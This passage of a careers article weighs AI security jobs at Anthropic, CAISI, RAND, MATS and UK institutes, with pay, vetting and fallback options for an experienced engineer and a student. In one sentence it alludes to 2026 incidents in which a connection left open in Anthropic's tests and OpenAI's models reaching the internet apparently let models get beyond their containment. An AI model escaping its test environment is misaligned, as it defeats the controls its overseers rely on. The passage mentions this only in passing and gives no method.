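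The argument is convincing for protecting weights, where most of the attack routes are familiar. It is weaker for research on poisoned training data or secret loyalties, which requires training and examining models. AI skills also come first in some government jobs. CAISI wants applicants for its team that assesses frontier models to have experience in machine learning or software engineering, and doesn't ask for a security background. 80,000 Hours itself says the rare people with deep knowledge of both fields are among those in greatest demand.

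### An engineer and a student

80,000 Hours would advise an engineer who has spent ten years securing a large cloud company's systems to start applying now and learn about AI along the way. She has enough experience for both of the Anthropic jobs, which require at least seven and eight years. She could also try the field first through a four-month, mostly remote programme for experienced professionals, described in Effective Altruism's *Heron AI Security Fellowship*. The programme's previous round closed in December 2025.

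She should also consider whether she would like the work. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues in AI safety may know little about security, so she might get little feedback, and that what she builds may never be used much. MATS says its SL5 placement is a bad fit for people who need heavily structured guidance. A good engineer who relies on an experienced manager might do better at an AI developer with a large security team.

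Few people are ready for the most senior jobs. In one Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a participant wanted more heads of security who could tell a chief executive that an attacker could steal all the company's secrets for about $100,000, then choose protections that staff would tolerate. Another agreed but pointed out that such people are usually senior and that effective altruists tend to be young.

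A computer science student can't apply for most of these jobs yet. 80,000 Hours advises students to quickly become experts in a narrow area, such as one way of verifying hardware or one technique in AI control, and to look for a fellowship or a place in a leading research group. Its suggestions include Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Dawn Song's research. RAND is one of the more accessible employers because its most junior security residents need only a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject.

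The student could apply to MATS from 17 December 2026 for a programme that runs from 1 June to 20 August 2027. It pays a $19,200 stipend and provides free housing. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, though it selects people who were already likely to work in those fields. Some placements don't suit beginners. For example, the SL5 mentors ask for experience leading a project and at least three years in security, infrastructure engineering or a similar field.

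### Are too many people retraining?

A mentor to effective altruists in technology careers argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the community could end up with too many security specialists and too few other technologists. People had begun asking the mentor how to retrain in security, though many could do as much good by staying in software or IT infrastructure. The mentor thought an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist would probably be safer than one with a security team and no other technologists, because experienced engineers build systems that are easier to secure.

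The break-ins of 2026 support this. A careful infrastructure engineer, whatever her job title, could have closed the connection left open in Anthropic's tests and made it harder for OpenAI's models to get online.

General shortage figures don't refute the mentor. BENS's *The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap* cites private estimates of as many as 522,000 unfilled security jobs in the United States and North America, but these cover the whole industry and reveal little about who can get hired. Saurabh (2026), in *The Bench You'll Need in Three Years Depends on Decisions You Make Now*, reports that postings for security analysts, the most common starting job, fell by about 25% between 2022 and 2024. He thinks plenty of people want to work in security but lack the skills employers need.

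Information security can have too many beginners and too few experts at the same time. Chaver and 80,000 Hours both count infrastructure among the scarcest skills, so an experienced infrastructure engineer can apply to AI organisations without first retraining as a security specialist. A student has more reason to worry, because the reported shortage doesn't guarantee her a first job.

### Pay, clearances and secrecy

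AI developers pay far more than governments. In December 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, advertised a CAISI job whose top salary was less than half the bottom of Anthropic's range. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer, AISI* and a June 2026 advertisement for a security researcher at The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, show that pay varies in Britain too. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) gives a pay range for policy research.

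| Employer and job | Advertised annual pay | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security engineer (both jobs) | $405,000–485,000 | At least seven or eight years' experience |
| CAISI, AI evaluation | $120,579–195,200 | US citizenship; work in person in Washington or San Francisco |
| RAND, AI policy resident | $110,900–183,300 | Fixed term |
| UK AI Security Institute, research engineer | £85,000–135,000 | London; some jobs need security vetting |
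| Alan Turing Institute, security researcher | £45,505–51,465 | London; two-year contract; eligibility for the highest level of vetting |

80,000 Hours says that even nonprofits and small companies can match ordinary security salaries, but the Turing job pays less.

Nationality can matter as much as skill. NIST says CAISI employs only US citizens. In Britain, according to AISI, the lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. A foreign researcher who had lived in London for five years could qualify for some government work but probably not for the Turing job. Anthropic sponsors visas, though it can't get one for every candidate.

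Government jobs can also be insecure. CAISI's recruits may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless they receive written certification that keeping them advances the public interest. They must also pass a drug test and disclose their finances. CAISI says it has a "severe shortage of candidates", but this is weak evidence of a shortage of security specialists, because the phrase comes from the authority it uses to hire quickly and applies to whole occupations. In Britain, the AI Security Institute accepted applications for its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* role until 19 July 2026, but its careers page now lists no open technical roles.

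80,000 Hours says much of the most important work is in the United States, with Britain second. Anthropic's experimental job involves secure rooms in its San Francisco office, and the SL5 mentors want people who are open to working in the Bay Area. RAND is more flexible. In August, the Opportunities Board listed one of RAND's security residencies as remote within the United States.

Secrecy is a drawback of some security jobs that isn't reflected in their salaries. Someone who guards model weights or holds a clearance may be unable to describe her best work to her next employer, even though 80,000 Hours compares the field's culture to open-source software, with a lot of public discussion. The dismissals at OpenAI also give her good reason to ask, before accepting a job, what she may tell outside auditors.

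### If no AI job appears

An experienced engineer risks little by applying, because she can return to ordinary security work, some of which is valuable in its own right. One federal job on USAJOBS, the US government's recruitment site, involves breaking into the systems of agencies and critical infrastructure operators, with permission, to show them how a real attacker would do it. Chaver thinks this area is relatively well resourced, but the work still protects things people depend on.

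A student's fallback is less certain and depends on what she has learned. US Tech Force, a federal programme that brings technical people into government, has a cybersecurity role that is also open to participants in a scholarship scheme, according to OPM, the government's personnel office. But the advice to specialise quickly can conflict with the need for a fallback. A bank or phone company may want someone who can design chips that protect secret data, while a narrow technique for controlling untrustworthy AI might interest only a handful of employers. A student unsure of getting an AI job would do better to start with cloud infrastructure or hardware security and use AI systems for her practice projects.
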